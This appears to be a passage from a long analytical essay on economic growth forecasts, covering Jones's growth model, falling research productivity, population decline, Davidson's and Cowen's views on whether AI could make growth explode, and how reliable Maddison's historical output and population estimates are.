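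A skeptic making the same argument in 1700 would have failed to foresee the Industrial Revolution. The printing press, gunpowder, the mechanical clock and ocean-going ships had all changed the world, yet on the usual estimates growth had remained very slow. It would have seemed sensible to expect the next invention to leave it slow too.

The philosopher David Chalmers supports the idea of runaway AI progress with an example from the very early history of computing. Thorstad similarly objects that growth at one point on a curve is poor evidence about the rest of it. The 150 years of steady growth cover far more than one point, but they are still one stretch of history, and Jones's chart covers only one country.

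The skeptic can answer that the last 150 years are the right baseline because their institutions and data resemble ours. We have proper economic statistics for much of the period, whereas figures for the ancient world are reconstructions. AI will also have to spread through an economy of companies, regulators, hospitals and trade unions, and we can learn very little about these from the farming era.

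The Gradient's essay has some good examples of obstacles to technological change. Train drivers on the London Underground earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. Nuclear power's share of the world's energy has been stagnant since the 1990s. Regulation and complicated physical processes slow housing, energy, transportation and healthcare, which together make up more than a third of the US economy. Jones adds that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. If an AI system designs a new drug in 2035, people will still need to test, approve and prescribe it.

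I think this is the skeptic's best point about the next decade or two. It's less convincing about the whole century, because it holds only if the future resembles the recent past in whatever respect has kept growth steady. In Jones's theory, ideas come from people, so the number of people looking for ideas limits how fast income per person can grow in the long run. Every technology on his list made those people more productive, but none could replace them in looking for ideas.

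If AI remains a tool for human researchers, it belongs on that list and 2% is a sensible baseline. But if it can do the research itself, the number of researchers could grow much faster than any human population ever has. That hasn't happened in the last 150 years, so we can't use that period to predict what growth would look like if it did.

The same theory makes 2% an uncertain baseline even without AI. Jones worries that population growth is slowing and may turn negative, which would leave fewer people to find new ideas. A skeptic who expects 2% growth for the rest of the century would then have to explain what will sustain it.

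## The view that fast growth is a passing phase

Skeptics who trust the 2% trend expect the next century of growth to resemble the last one. Other people agree with Karnofsky that modern growth is very unusual, but they expect it to fade. They think fast growth had particular causes, some of which are running out. If they are right, a forecast of steady 2% growth is probably wrong too.

Much of the theory comes from Jones, whose chart of steady US growth the skeptics rely on.

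### From people to ideas to growth

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) starts from a difference between ideas and other goods. A company that wants to equip a million workers with computers has to buy a million computers, but once somebody has written a spreadsheet program, all the workers can use it at the same time. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person.

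More researchers find more ideas, which raise productivity. Jones assumes that each percentage gain in productivity takes more work than the one before, so steady growth needs an ever larger number of researchers. A country can add researchers for a while by moving people into research, but the share of people who do research can't exceed 100%. In the long run, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, so when population growth slows, income growth slows too.

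Economists call this *semi-endogenous growth*. Growth comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. In symbols:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population, n, this means that λ × n = β × (growth rate of A). Income per person grows σ times as fast as A, where σ measures how much ideas matter for production. So:

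long-run growth of income per person = (λσ ÷ β) × n = γ × n

For example, if λ and σ are 1 and β is 3, roughly what Jones finds for the US economy, then γ is 1/3. Every time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers (2 × 2 × 2) to keep it growing at the same rate. If the population grows by 1% a year, income per person grows by only about 0.33% a year and doubles in about 210 years, compared with 35 years at the usual 2%.

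### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

The crucial assumption is that β is above zero, and there is a lot of evidence for it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept doubling about every two years only because companies kept adding researchers.

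In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues divide productivity growth in the whole US economy by the number of researchers that the country's research spending could hire. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen somewhat, so productivity growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold. The estimate of a halving every 13 years comes from this decline.

Research productivity has fallen steeply across the whole economy, even when the gains from new technologies are counted. This suggests that the decline is not only due to old technologies running out of improvements. Bloom and colleagues also find declines for most of the crops they study, for cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of their sample of firms. One of their two measures for cotton shows an increase.

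Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on how they are measured, though. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a post from a US think tank, asks why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The distinction matters for chips, where β is only 0.2. When β is below 1, gains of a fixed absolute size get easier even while each doubling gets harder. But for the whole economy β is about 3, so even gains of a fixed size have been getting harder.

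The cause of the decline in research productivity is less certain than the decline itself. Bloom and colleagues mention that firms may be doing more research to defend their market position, or that cuts to basic research may have lowered productivity. Better policy could reverse either. Falling research productivity also doesn't slow growth by itself, since it fell throughout the period in which US income grew at a steady 2% a year. Growth slows only if the number of researchers stops growing fast enough to make up for it.

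### Where the 2% came from

If population growth of 1% a year supports income growth of only about 0.3%, something else must have produced most of the 2% that Americans got used to. Jones divides up US growth since the 1950s roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it can't last |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share has a maximum |
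| More education | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| Better use of people's talents, as discrimination fell | 0.3 | The gains end once people are in the right jobs |
| A larger share of people in paid work | 0.2 | The share has a maximum |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It can last only while the population grows |

Every source of growth except population growth is a one-time gain spread over many decades. Education has already levelled off. Americans born in the 1970s got almost 14 years of schooling, twice as much as those born in the 1880s, but later generations seem to get slightly less. If the other gains also end, Jones forecasts long-run growth of 0.3% a year, "an enormous slowdown".

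Jones calls these numbers back-of-the-envelope. He assumed that γ was 1/3 and used this to work out how fast the share of researchers had grown. He also cites studies of historical migration that give values of γ between 0.7 and 1.3. At those values, a population growing by 1% a year would support income growth of 0.7% to 1.3% a year, so growth would still slow, but much less.

The slowdown would probably also be gradual. Suppose that ideas are growing by 1% a year in the example above, and that growth in the number of researchers suddenly drops from 3% a year to 1%. By Jones's formula, the growth rate of ideas would take about 29 years to fall halfway to its new long-run rate of 0.33%.

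The number of US researchers grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but only 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Over the same periods, the rate in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, so it matters how much Chinese research has extended the frontier rather than catching up with it. Weak US productivity growth since 2007 fits the theory, although the stronger figure for 2025, which covers only one year, does not.

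### A shrinking population

Population forecasts have become much less favorable to growth. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In the central projection, as summarized by the sustainable development think tank IISD, population peaks at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Growth from about 8.2 billion in 2024 to that peak would average just under 0.4% a year. In the example with γ at 1/3, this would support income growth of about 0.13% a year.

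The peak could come sooner. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in a new paper, expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. They think women worldwide are probably already having too few children to keep the population stable in the long run. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of the 236 national fertility trends they estimate point downward, and none has levelled off.

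Fertility could rebound, but there is little historical evidence that it will. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered. Payments to parents can raise annual birth rates by changing when people have children, without much effect on how many they have.

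If the number of researchers also shrinks, the model predicts a much worse outcome than slow growth. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, concludes that living standards would stagnate while the population gradually vanished. In the example with β at 3, suppose ideas are growing by 1% a year when the number of researchers starts to fall by 1% a year. Income per person would never rise more than about 59% from its starting level, an increase that an economy growing at 2% a year achieves in 23 years.

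But the number of researchers could keep growing for a time after the population stops. By Jones's 2021 count, fewer than 10 million people out of more than 7 billion were doing research full time. He estimates that development in China, India and elsewhere could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over a century. Removing the barriers that keep women out of invention might add up to 0.3 points in the United States. Even if both gains came in full, adding them to his 0.3 points from population growth would give a total of about 1% a year, half the historical trend.

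The timing also limits how relevant this is to AI. On the UN's projection, the population will still be growing in 2060, the year by which Karnofsky thought transformative AI was about 50% likely. On the more pessimistic projection, it will have peaked only a few years earlier. Slower growth in research could delay AI, but population decline will hardly have started by 2060.

### The break around 1960

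Population may also explain why growth stopped accelerating. Von Foerster's curve, which reached infinity in November 2026, described a feedback loop in which people invent better ways to produce food, the extra food supports more people, and the larger population invents faster. Suppose the population was 100 million in AD 1 and took 1,000 years to double, and each later doubling took half as long as the last. The population would be 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500 and 800 million in 1750, and the curve would reach infinity around 2000.

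The loop depended on people turning extra resources into extra children. In the twentieth century, more and more couples had fewer children than they could feed. Von Foerster published his curve in 1960, and world population fell below it almost immediately. In 2024, two years before the predicted date, there were only about 8.2 billion people. The world economy also stopped accelerating around 1960. Its doubling time had been shrinking, with interruptions, for thousands of years, but has since stayed at roughly two decades.

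This explanation is better than Karnofsky's suggestion that the pause might be a "blip", because the same mechanism explains both why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating. Anyone who expects the acceleration to resume has to explain what will replace population growth in the feedback loop.

The date of the break is less certain. US income per person had already settled into steady growth by about 1870, long before world population left its curve. How large the break looks also depends on the chart's time axis. On a logarithmic axis showing the years remaining until 2020, the points from 1960 to 2010 are spread widely, because the time remaining falls from 60 years to 10, a sixfold change. On one showing the years remaining until 2100, it falls only from 140 to 90, so the same points bunch together near the old trend line. Growth has not sped up since 1960 whichever axis is used,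 but the choice can make the last sixty years look like either a broken trend or a small deviation from one.

### A revolution that happens only once

The economic historian Brad DeLong offers a less mathematical version of this view in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (Equitable Growth, 2017). The title refers to a 2010 blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. For almost all of history, most people farmed, herded, spun, dug and built. In the richest places, only a small and shrinking share of people still do this work, mostly by controlling machines. The others teach, nurse, entertain, do research and provide services to each other.

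DeLong thinks these places have "crossed a great divide". The years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow. He expects much of the history of this century and the next to be about other countries catching up. When he wrote, only about 10% of people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year.

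On this reading, the growth anomaly comes from societies moving out of farming and into another way of life, which they can do only once. DeLong doesn't conclude that growth will stop, and poorer countries could keep gross world product rising for a long time by catching up. He also gives no reason why another such change couldn't follow. A farmer in ancient Egypt could have said that the great change, from foraging to farming, was already in the past, when the move out of farming was still to come.

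### S-curves and near-zero growth

Many things that grow exponentially slow down as they approach a limit, tracing an S-shaped curve. Children and bacteria in a dish both grow quickly and then stop. In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) thinks the economy might be following a similar path. He cites the physicist Theodore Modis for the possibility that growth peaked between about 1960 and 1980.

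The percentage growth rate of world output rose for thousands of years. A simple S-curve doesn't fit this record, because its percentage growth rate is highest at the start and falls from then on. To fit, a curve's growth rate has to rise to a peak and then decline, and Vinding considers a model in which the rise and decline are roughly symmetrical around the 1960s.

Vinding's main evidence is that the world economy was growing by about 6% a year in 1965, has doubled three times since, and now grows by about 3%. Before that, apart from rare fluctuations, three doublings had always brought faster growth. He concludes only that there is a "non-trivial" probability that peak growth is behind us, and he doesn't think this is the most likely case.

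Vinding's figures also overlap with the argument from population, so they aren't an entirely separate reason to expect decline for a reader who has already counted the end of the population loop. World population growth has fallen from about 2% a year to less than 1% since the 1960s, which accounts directly for about a third of the slowdown. The 1960s also included rapid catch-up growth in Europe and Japan.

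Vinding is much more confident that growth must soon fall to nearly zero because of physical limits, but he means soon on a cosmic timescale. Today's growth rate could continue for centuries before it became impossible. He also takes seriously Hanson's suggestion of a new growth mode in which the economy doubles about every two weeks. At that rate, it would hit the same limits within a century or two. Growth could therefore explode before it fades, so confidence that it will end is almost no help in predicting growth this century.

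The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses S-curves to argue the opposite. According to Fisher and Severini, he agrees that each technology levels off but thinks each gives rise to another with a steeper curve, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. But US growth has stayed steady since 1870, even though new technologies kept appearing.

### Researchers who aren't people

The prediction that growth will fade assumes that people do the research. If AI could do it, the old feedback loop could restart, with extra output funding more AIs to do research instead of feeding more children. In Jones's 2021 paper, growth explodes if machines replace people in every task, at least until useful ideas run out. At the time, this scenario seemed "quite far-fetched" to him, though he noted that many AI experts gave it a real chance of happening within a century.

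This reply needs evidence about AI, which the growth chart doesn't provide. Two people could agree on every figure since 5000 BC and on Jones's equation, yet disagree about whether to expect stagnation or explosive growth, because only one of them thinks AI will be able to choose good research problems and solve them without human help.

In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky recommends Jones's 2021 paper and says that its ideas make intuitive sense and, if true, seem very important for the long-run future. He can accept that growth would fade in a world where only people do research, because he expects AI to do research too.

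## The view that history only widens the range of possible futures

The forecasts from Jones's equation and Roodman's curve each depend on a theory of past growth. But both theories could be wrong, and someone who thinks nobody really knows why growth sped up and then steadied has no basis for a confident forecast in either direction.

Davidson calls this view the "ignorance story" in his report on explosive growth. He finds it reasonable and gives it some weight, though he also has his own theories.

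### How little ignorance rules out

Davidson weighs the steady 2% growth trend in the richest countries against the long acceleration of gross world product. Annual growth in gross world product took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Naively extending that pattern gives 30% growth within a few decades. Davidson trusts the steady record more for the near future because its figures are newer and better, and gives the long record more weight the further ahead he looks. On these two trends alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it.

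This view conflicts with what many people believe, even though it may seem noncommittal. To rule out explosive growth, you have to reject every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do if you also say that nobody understands growth. People who are sure that an explosion is coming have a similar problem, since they must trust a particular theory of why growth sped up.

Some objections to forecasts of explosive growth are only reasons to be less confident in them. For example, when Roodman fitted his model to a record that starts a million years ago, it implied a 98% chance that civilization would eventually collapse, with high confidence that this would happen within the first few hundred thousand years. A model that does so badly on prehistory may also do badly on the future. Davidson replies that ideas couldn't spread quickly before people had language, so the model was never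 likely to fit that period. But even if the objection succeeds, it only makes Roodman's date of 2043 less credible and gives no reason to expect 2% growth instead.

Hanson thinks growth rose in a few sudden steps rather than along a smooth curve. That view doesn't help the skeptic much, because anyone who accepts the earlier steps but rules out another has to explain why they have stopped. Being unable to imagine a cause isn't enough, since people before the Industrial Revolution probably couldn't have imagined one either. But there have been so few steps that Davidson doesn't trust Hanson's attempt to predict when the next will come.

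Steady growth is also hard to explain. In Jones's equation for the growth rate of ideas, R^λ ÷ A^β, a fixed number of researchers produces constant growth only if β is exactly zero. If β is even slightly higher, growth fades towards nothing, and if it is slightly lower, growth speeds up without limit. Many growth models need some parameter to have an exact value like this, and economists have struggled to explain why it would. Davidson therefore became more inclined to see the last century as a transition, either to slower growth or back to acceleration. He still thinks there is about a 20% chance that some mechanism will keep growth steady until 2100, though he isn't sure what it would be.

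The best evidence against this much uncertainty is that economists don't seem to share it. Davidson cites a 2018 survey in which no expert gave more than a 10% chance to growth in world income per person averaging over 6% a year until 2100. Their combined forecast was 2.1% a year with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, which puts 30% growth about 25 standard deviations away. But the experts rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. The survey also gave them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, and it didn't ask about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. Many of them must have known about the longer record, so their answers deserve some weight, but we don't know whether they had considered it and decided it was irrelevant.

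### Why Davidson claims so little

Davidson wrote his report partly to check a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which was based on the cost of training brain-sized models and gave transformative AI about an 80% chance by 2100. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20–30% a year. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% until 2100, AI of this kind couldn't arrive this century, however promising the research looked. Davidson searched for such reasons and didn't find any.

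This is why he claims only that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI, which is not a prediction that it will arrive. Cotra's forecast passed a test that it could have failed, but that doesn't show that 80% is right.

Davidson spreads his own probabilities widely. For growth in world output per person, he gives:

- about 30% to explosive growth that starts before 2100 and lasts more than ten years
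- about 8% to a smaller acceleration, to more than 5% a year for over 20 years
- about 25% to growth that stays in its recent range
- about 40% to growth that falls below 1.5% a year.

He rounded these figures, so they add up to slightly more than 100%. He thinks a slowdown is most likely, mainly because he expects population growth to slow. On a different day, he says, he might have put explosive growth as low as 15% or as high as 60%, so the exact number is unreliable. He is more confident that explosive growth, steady growth and a slowdown should each get a probability above 10%.

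It would be easy to take the 30% as what history teaches, but most of it comes from Davidson's beliefs about AI. He puts the chance of AI that can do anything a top remote worker can do, by 2080, at about 45%. If that happens, he gives explosive growth about a 60% chance. If it doesn't, he gives explosive growth from some other cause only 2%. Together:

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 ≈ 0.28

The second part of the sum adds only about one percentage point. Davidson thinks a figure of 5–10% would also be reasonable there, but even 10% would add only five or six points. The long record has some influence on the 60%, since he uses it to choose between theories of growth. Still, someone who expected little from AI would get a very small chance of explosive growth, however strange they found the last 200 years.

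### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, takes uncertainty much further. His Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) also begins with how unusual our era is, but unlike Karnofsky, he thinks recent decades stand out because they were so calm. For nearly all of living memory, the United States has dominated much of the world, Americans have been fairly safe, and there has been no "truly radical technological change". In his view, Americans have been living in a bubble outside of history.

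The claim about technology is debatable, since those decades brought the personal computer and the internet. But Cowen could answer that these changed daily life much less than electricity or the car did, and Jones's steady 2% growth rate is at least consistent with his claim.

Cowen thinks AI is now bursting the bubble and will be transformative, but he doubts that anyone can say where it will lead. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped to bring about the wars of religion and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody at the time really foresaw these effects, and he thinks the same was true of fossil fuels. His answer to people who fear that AI will kill everyone is therefore "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also suspects that people get gloomier the longer they argue about the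 future, because it is easier to describe how everything could end than how a new kind of society would hold together. This is a good reason to discount vivid stories of disaster, but we can't infer from it how likely a disaster is.

Cowen concludes that we should "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI. Agnosticism alone doesn't support that conclusion, so he adds several claims about the world. He argues that the calm is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are, and that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other dangers. He also argues that America leads in AI, and that if it waited, China might shape the technology instead. He sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation to prevent this. Some of these claims may be right, but they are also fairly confident predictions, and Cowen thinks nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radical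 new technology.

Cowen also puts the burden of proof on one side. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) posted a description of an interview in which he argued that people who think AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. They may well need to, but if nobody can foresee the outcome, people who expect AI to go well need to make a case too.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

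The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He uses "safe uncertainty fallacy" to mean the step from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have almost no idea what it was going to do, and few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander struggles to see how Cowen gets from uncertainty to reassurance, so he considers a few possible arguments. One is that hardly anything kills off humanity, so the starting probability of extinction should be very low. Alexander replies that this depends on what you count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, but by his rough count, a species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and the successor wiped it out every time. His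 version of prehistory is far too neat, but it is enough to show that choosing one count over the other requires an argument.

Or perhaps Cowen means that there are so many possible futures that each of them, including extinction, is unlikely. But that reasoning counts every future on the list equally, so you could get any probability you liked by making the list longer. "The aliens want to study us" and "the aliens' religion requires them to give us gingerbread cookies" are each one item on the list, but they aren't equally likely.

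Many different futures can also end the same way. If AI could cause a catastrophe in 40 ways, each with a 1% chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance of catastrophe would be 40%, though each way would be a distant possibility. So even if Cowen is right that every detailed story is improbable, we can't infer the total chance of catastrophe from that.

Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he too thinks we will probably survive. He just objects to using ignorance as the reason. But his own rule for total uncertainty, which is to give 50% to any statement you know nothing about, doesn't work either. For the starship, that would mean giving 50% each to the claims that the aliens are hostile, friendly and indifferent, which adds up to 150%. Ignorance is no more a reason for 50% than for zero. You have to decide how to divide up the possibilities, which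 takes some knowledge of the subject or at least some assumptions about it.

Even if nobody understands growth, that doesn't justify planning on the familiar 2% a year or assuming that an explosion is as likely as not. Davidson's 30% estimate for an explosion is shaky, but he gives reasons for it that other people can check and dispute.

### Deciding what to do without knowing

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, agrees with Cowen that no specific scenario deserves much weight, but he uses that uncertainty to argue for preparation. He expects advanced AI to be the most powerful weapon ever built, and he thinks its builders need reliable control over it. He points to Cold War accidents in which stray geese nearly set off nuclear warning systems. People didn't need to foresee those particular accidents to know that guarding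 against accidental launches was worthwhile.

He proposes a crash program of research on controlling AI, like the one that sped up Covid vaccines in the United States, and independent safety tests before companies release powerful new models. He doesn't want to stop AI development, and he shares Cowen's worry about China. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years, and considered that high enough to justify the effort. Cowen also supports AI safety research and has funded some of it, so they disagree more about how urgent preparation is than about whether to prepare.

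Aschenbrenner also recalls that a year earlier, when Karnofsky was saying that AGI could come soon, Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt and that nobody could really predict these things. Cowen has since changed his mind about how fast AI is moving. The episode illustrates a risk of agnosticism, because people who say that anything could happen can easily go on acting as if nothing will change. It doesn't show that Cowen is wrong about extinction.

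The same uncertainty can support more caution than Aschenbrenner wants if some losses are permanent. Cowen expects readers to ask whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely, and he answers that we are leaving the ground anyway. But even if everyone has to fly eventually, they might still want to spend longer checking the plane. Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends on how much safer the extra checks would make it, and on what would happen in the meantime, such as another country developing it first. Answering those questions requires evidence about AI and about other governments, not just agreement that the future is hard to predict.

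Davidson thinks slowing growth is the most likely outcome. On his numbers, a government has good reason to make sure it can pay pensions if growth slows, but it can also prepare for AI that transforms the economy.

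## How well the historical record supports the claim of an anomaly

The arguments so far have mostly taken the long-run growth figures for granted. Nearly all of these figures go back to the economist Angus Maddison and a few earlier writers, and some rest on very little evidence. So it matters which parts of Karnofsky's argument need good data for the distant past.

### Two thousand years of growth

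Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimates output and population for the world and its regions in selected years. He states output in 1990 dollars and adjusts for differences in prices between countries. His totals imply these growth rates:

| Period | World output (% a year) | Years for output to double | Output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01 | 5,400 | 0.00 |
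| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 460 | 0.05 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.20 | 345 | 0.04 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 130 | 0.07 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 33 | 1.30 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82 | 38 | 0.88 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90 | 14 | 2.92 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05 | 23 | 1.41 |

More recently, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, as Roodman notes in a post for Open Philanthropy. That is about 3.7% a year.

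If anything, the growth anomaly is less than 200 years old. World output grew by less than 1% a year until about 1870 and has grown by around 2% or more a year since then.

The change also appears at different times in the two growth columns. From 1700 to 1820, total output grew more than twice as fast as in the two centuries before, but nearly all of the increase came from population, which rose 73%, while output per person rose only about 8%. Almost half of the extra output came from China, where Maddison assumes that income per person didn't change. Growth in output per person sped up only after 1820. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announces the latest revision of his data, reports that income per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020. It had risen by only about half in the previous eight centuries, according to the OECD's *The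 World Economy*.

### What a chart can and can't create

Suppose an economy starts at Maddison's figure for the year 1, $103 billion, and grows at a constant rate to his figure for 2001, $37 trillion. It would have to grow only 0.29% a year, doubling every 235 years. On a linear axis, it would look almost flat through the Middle Ages and then rise steeply, with half of all its growth coming after 1766. A viewer could easily conclude that something dramatic had happened in the eighteenth century, even though the growth rate never changed.

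The real economy followed a very different path:

| Year | Steady growth | Maddison's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | $1.9 trillion | $0.12 trillion |
| 1500 | $8.5 trillion | $0.25 trillion |
| 1820 | $21.8 trillion | $0.70 trillion |
| 2001 | $37.2 trillion | $37.2 trillion |

On a logarithmic axis, the imaginary economy is a straight line, while Maddison's estimates fall far below it and catch up only in the last two centuries. Average growth in his estimates rose from 0.1% a year before 1820 to 2.2% afterward, which makes his line about 20 times steeper.

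But the chart has too few points to show whether the line bends gradually or at a sharp corner. The long-run series in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) has estimates for only five years before 1820: 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700. A line drawn between them doesn't show what happened in the gaps. Maddison estimates that Western Europe's population fell by 29% between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, but the global series has no point for either year.

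The series also isn't independent evidence, because Our World in Data uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with growth rates from Maddison's data and its successor. It rounds the older totals to the nearest million dollars "to address uncertainty in the underlying data". Maddison's world total for the year 1 is over $100 billion, so the rounded figure still has about six significant digits, which is far more precision than anyone has about the Roman era.

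### How people estimated premodern output

For most of history, estimates of world output are population estimates multiplied by a guess about income. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC, for example, is 4 million people times $400 a year, Maddison's value for bare subsistence. In Maddison's table, average income in the year 1 is between $400 and $450 in every region.

The guess about income is reasonable. According to a post on Equitable Growth, a preindustrial population with plenty of food can double every generation, or grow about 2.5% a year, as European settlers in America did. World population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so most people must have lived close to subsistence. This conclusion would hold even if the 0.07% were wrong by a factor of ten.

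The population figures are the bigger problem. Maddison used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, to fill gaps after 1500 and relied on it extensively for earlier centuries. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote popular historical atlases. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. He thinks most of their pre-1500 figures are little more than guesses.

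McEvedy and Jones started from a country's first census and worked backwards where they could. For Burma, they cite one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet they give populations back to 400 BC. When they had no data for a country, they often based its population on a neighbor's. Their estimate for Afghanistan is exactly half their estimate for Iran in every year before 1900. They also based estimates on how many people they thought a type of economy could support, so using those estimates to measure the economy is partly circular.

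This circularity matters most for the shape of the curve. McEvedy and Jones put world population in AD 1 at 100 million below their total for AD 1000. They defended the AD 1 figure partly on the grounds that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected, so it can't be used to find out what sort of curve population followed. Maddison, who changed some of their figures, has a gap of only 37 million between the same two dates.

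Guinnane was mainly criticizing economists who compare individual countries. A world total could be more accurate than the country figures behind it if some of those figures were too high and others too low, but errors that come from a shared assumption don't cancel out. The estimates were wrong even for England and Wales, where McEvedy and Jones have the population growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, while later work based on records of births and deaths found that it shrank slightly.

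Evidence about income can also conflict. One well-known study from the 1950s found that the real wages of builders in southern England fell by 60% between 1500 and 1800. Maddison estimates that British income per person more than doubled between 1500 and 1820. He objects that builders were only about 5% of the workforce in 1700, and that many farm workers ate what they grew and so didn't suffer much from higher prices. Most historians now agree with him that these wages are a poor guide to average income, but he describes his own figures for the years before 1820 as more conjectural than the later ones.

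There is no independent second dataset to settle such questions. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, describes Maddison's project and a 1998 series by DeLong as the only serious attempts to estimate world growth over the very long run. DeLong combined Maddison's income figures with population estimates from the economist Michael Kremer, so agreement between the two series is weak evidence that either is accurate.

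### Did growth accelerate smoothly?

Kremer's population estimates come from a 1993 paper that is the classic source for the idea of smooth acceleration, driven by the feedback loop between people and ideas. The idea fits a simple equation:

growth rate = a × Y^b

Here Y is the size of the economy or population, and a is a constant. If b is 0, the growth rate is constant. If b is 1, as Kremer found for population, the growth rate doubles every time Y doubles. Roodman estimates that b is about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. At that value, the growth rate rises by 46% with each doubling of output, and each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. For any b above 0, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

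In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined whether growth followed this pattern before the Industrial Revolution and found "very little empirical support" for it. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. That period covers most of the time since farming began.

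Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence, including studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to track a region's population. He thought the best of this evidence weighed slightly against smooth acceleration, though he later gave about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data couldn't help decide the question. When he fitted the equation to population figures up to 1700, b could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes both steady growth and substantial acceleration. He concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well as smooth acceleration, and that we know little about earlier growth rates.

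Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted in the comments that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too unreliable to use, and that dropping them removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. A 50% error in the population for AD 1 would be enough to matter.

Whether population growth sped up during the farming era depends on how many people were alive in AD 1, which nobody knows. Suppose, following Roodman and Maddison, that there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 438 million in 1500. With Maddison's estimate of 231 million for AD 1, population grew by about 0.04% a year both before and after that date. With 168 million, which is 100 million below Maddison's figure for AD 1000, growth rose from about 0.04% a year before AD 1 to 0.06% after it.

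But Christiano didn't think this favored sudden jumps. The main rival to smooth acceleration, a series of three growth modes for foraging, farming and industry, has more adjustable parameters than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. People take it seriously mostly because of a general sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were abrupt, which he considered no more reliable than the data Garfinkel rejects. Growth has also risen in stages since 1500, when the data become more reliable. In Maddison's table it goes from 0.2% to 0.5%, then 0.9%, then 2.1%, which doesn't look like a jump from one steady rate to another.

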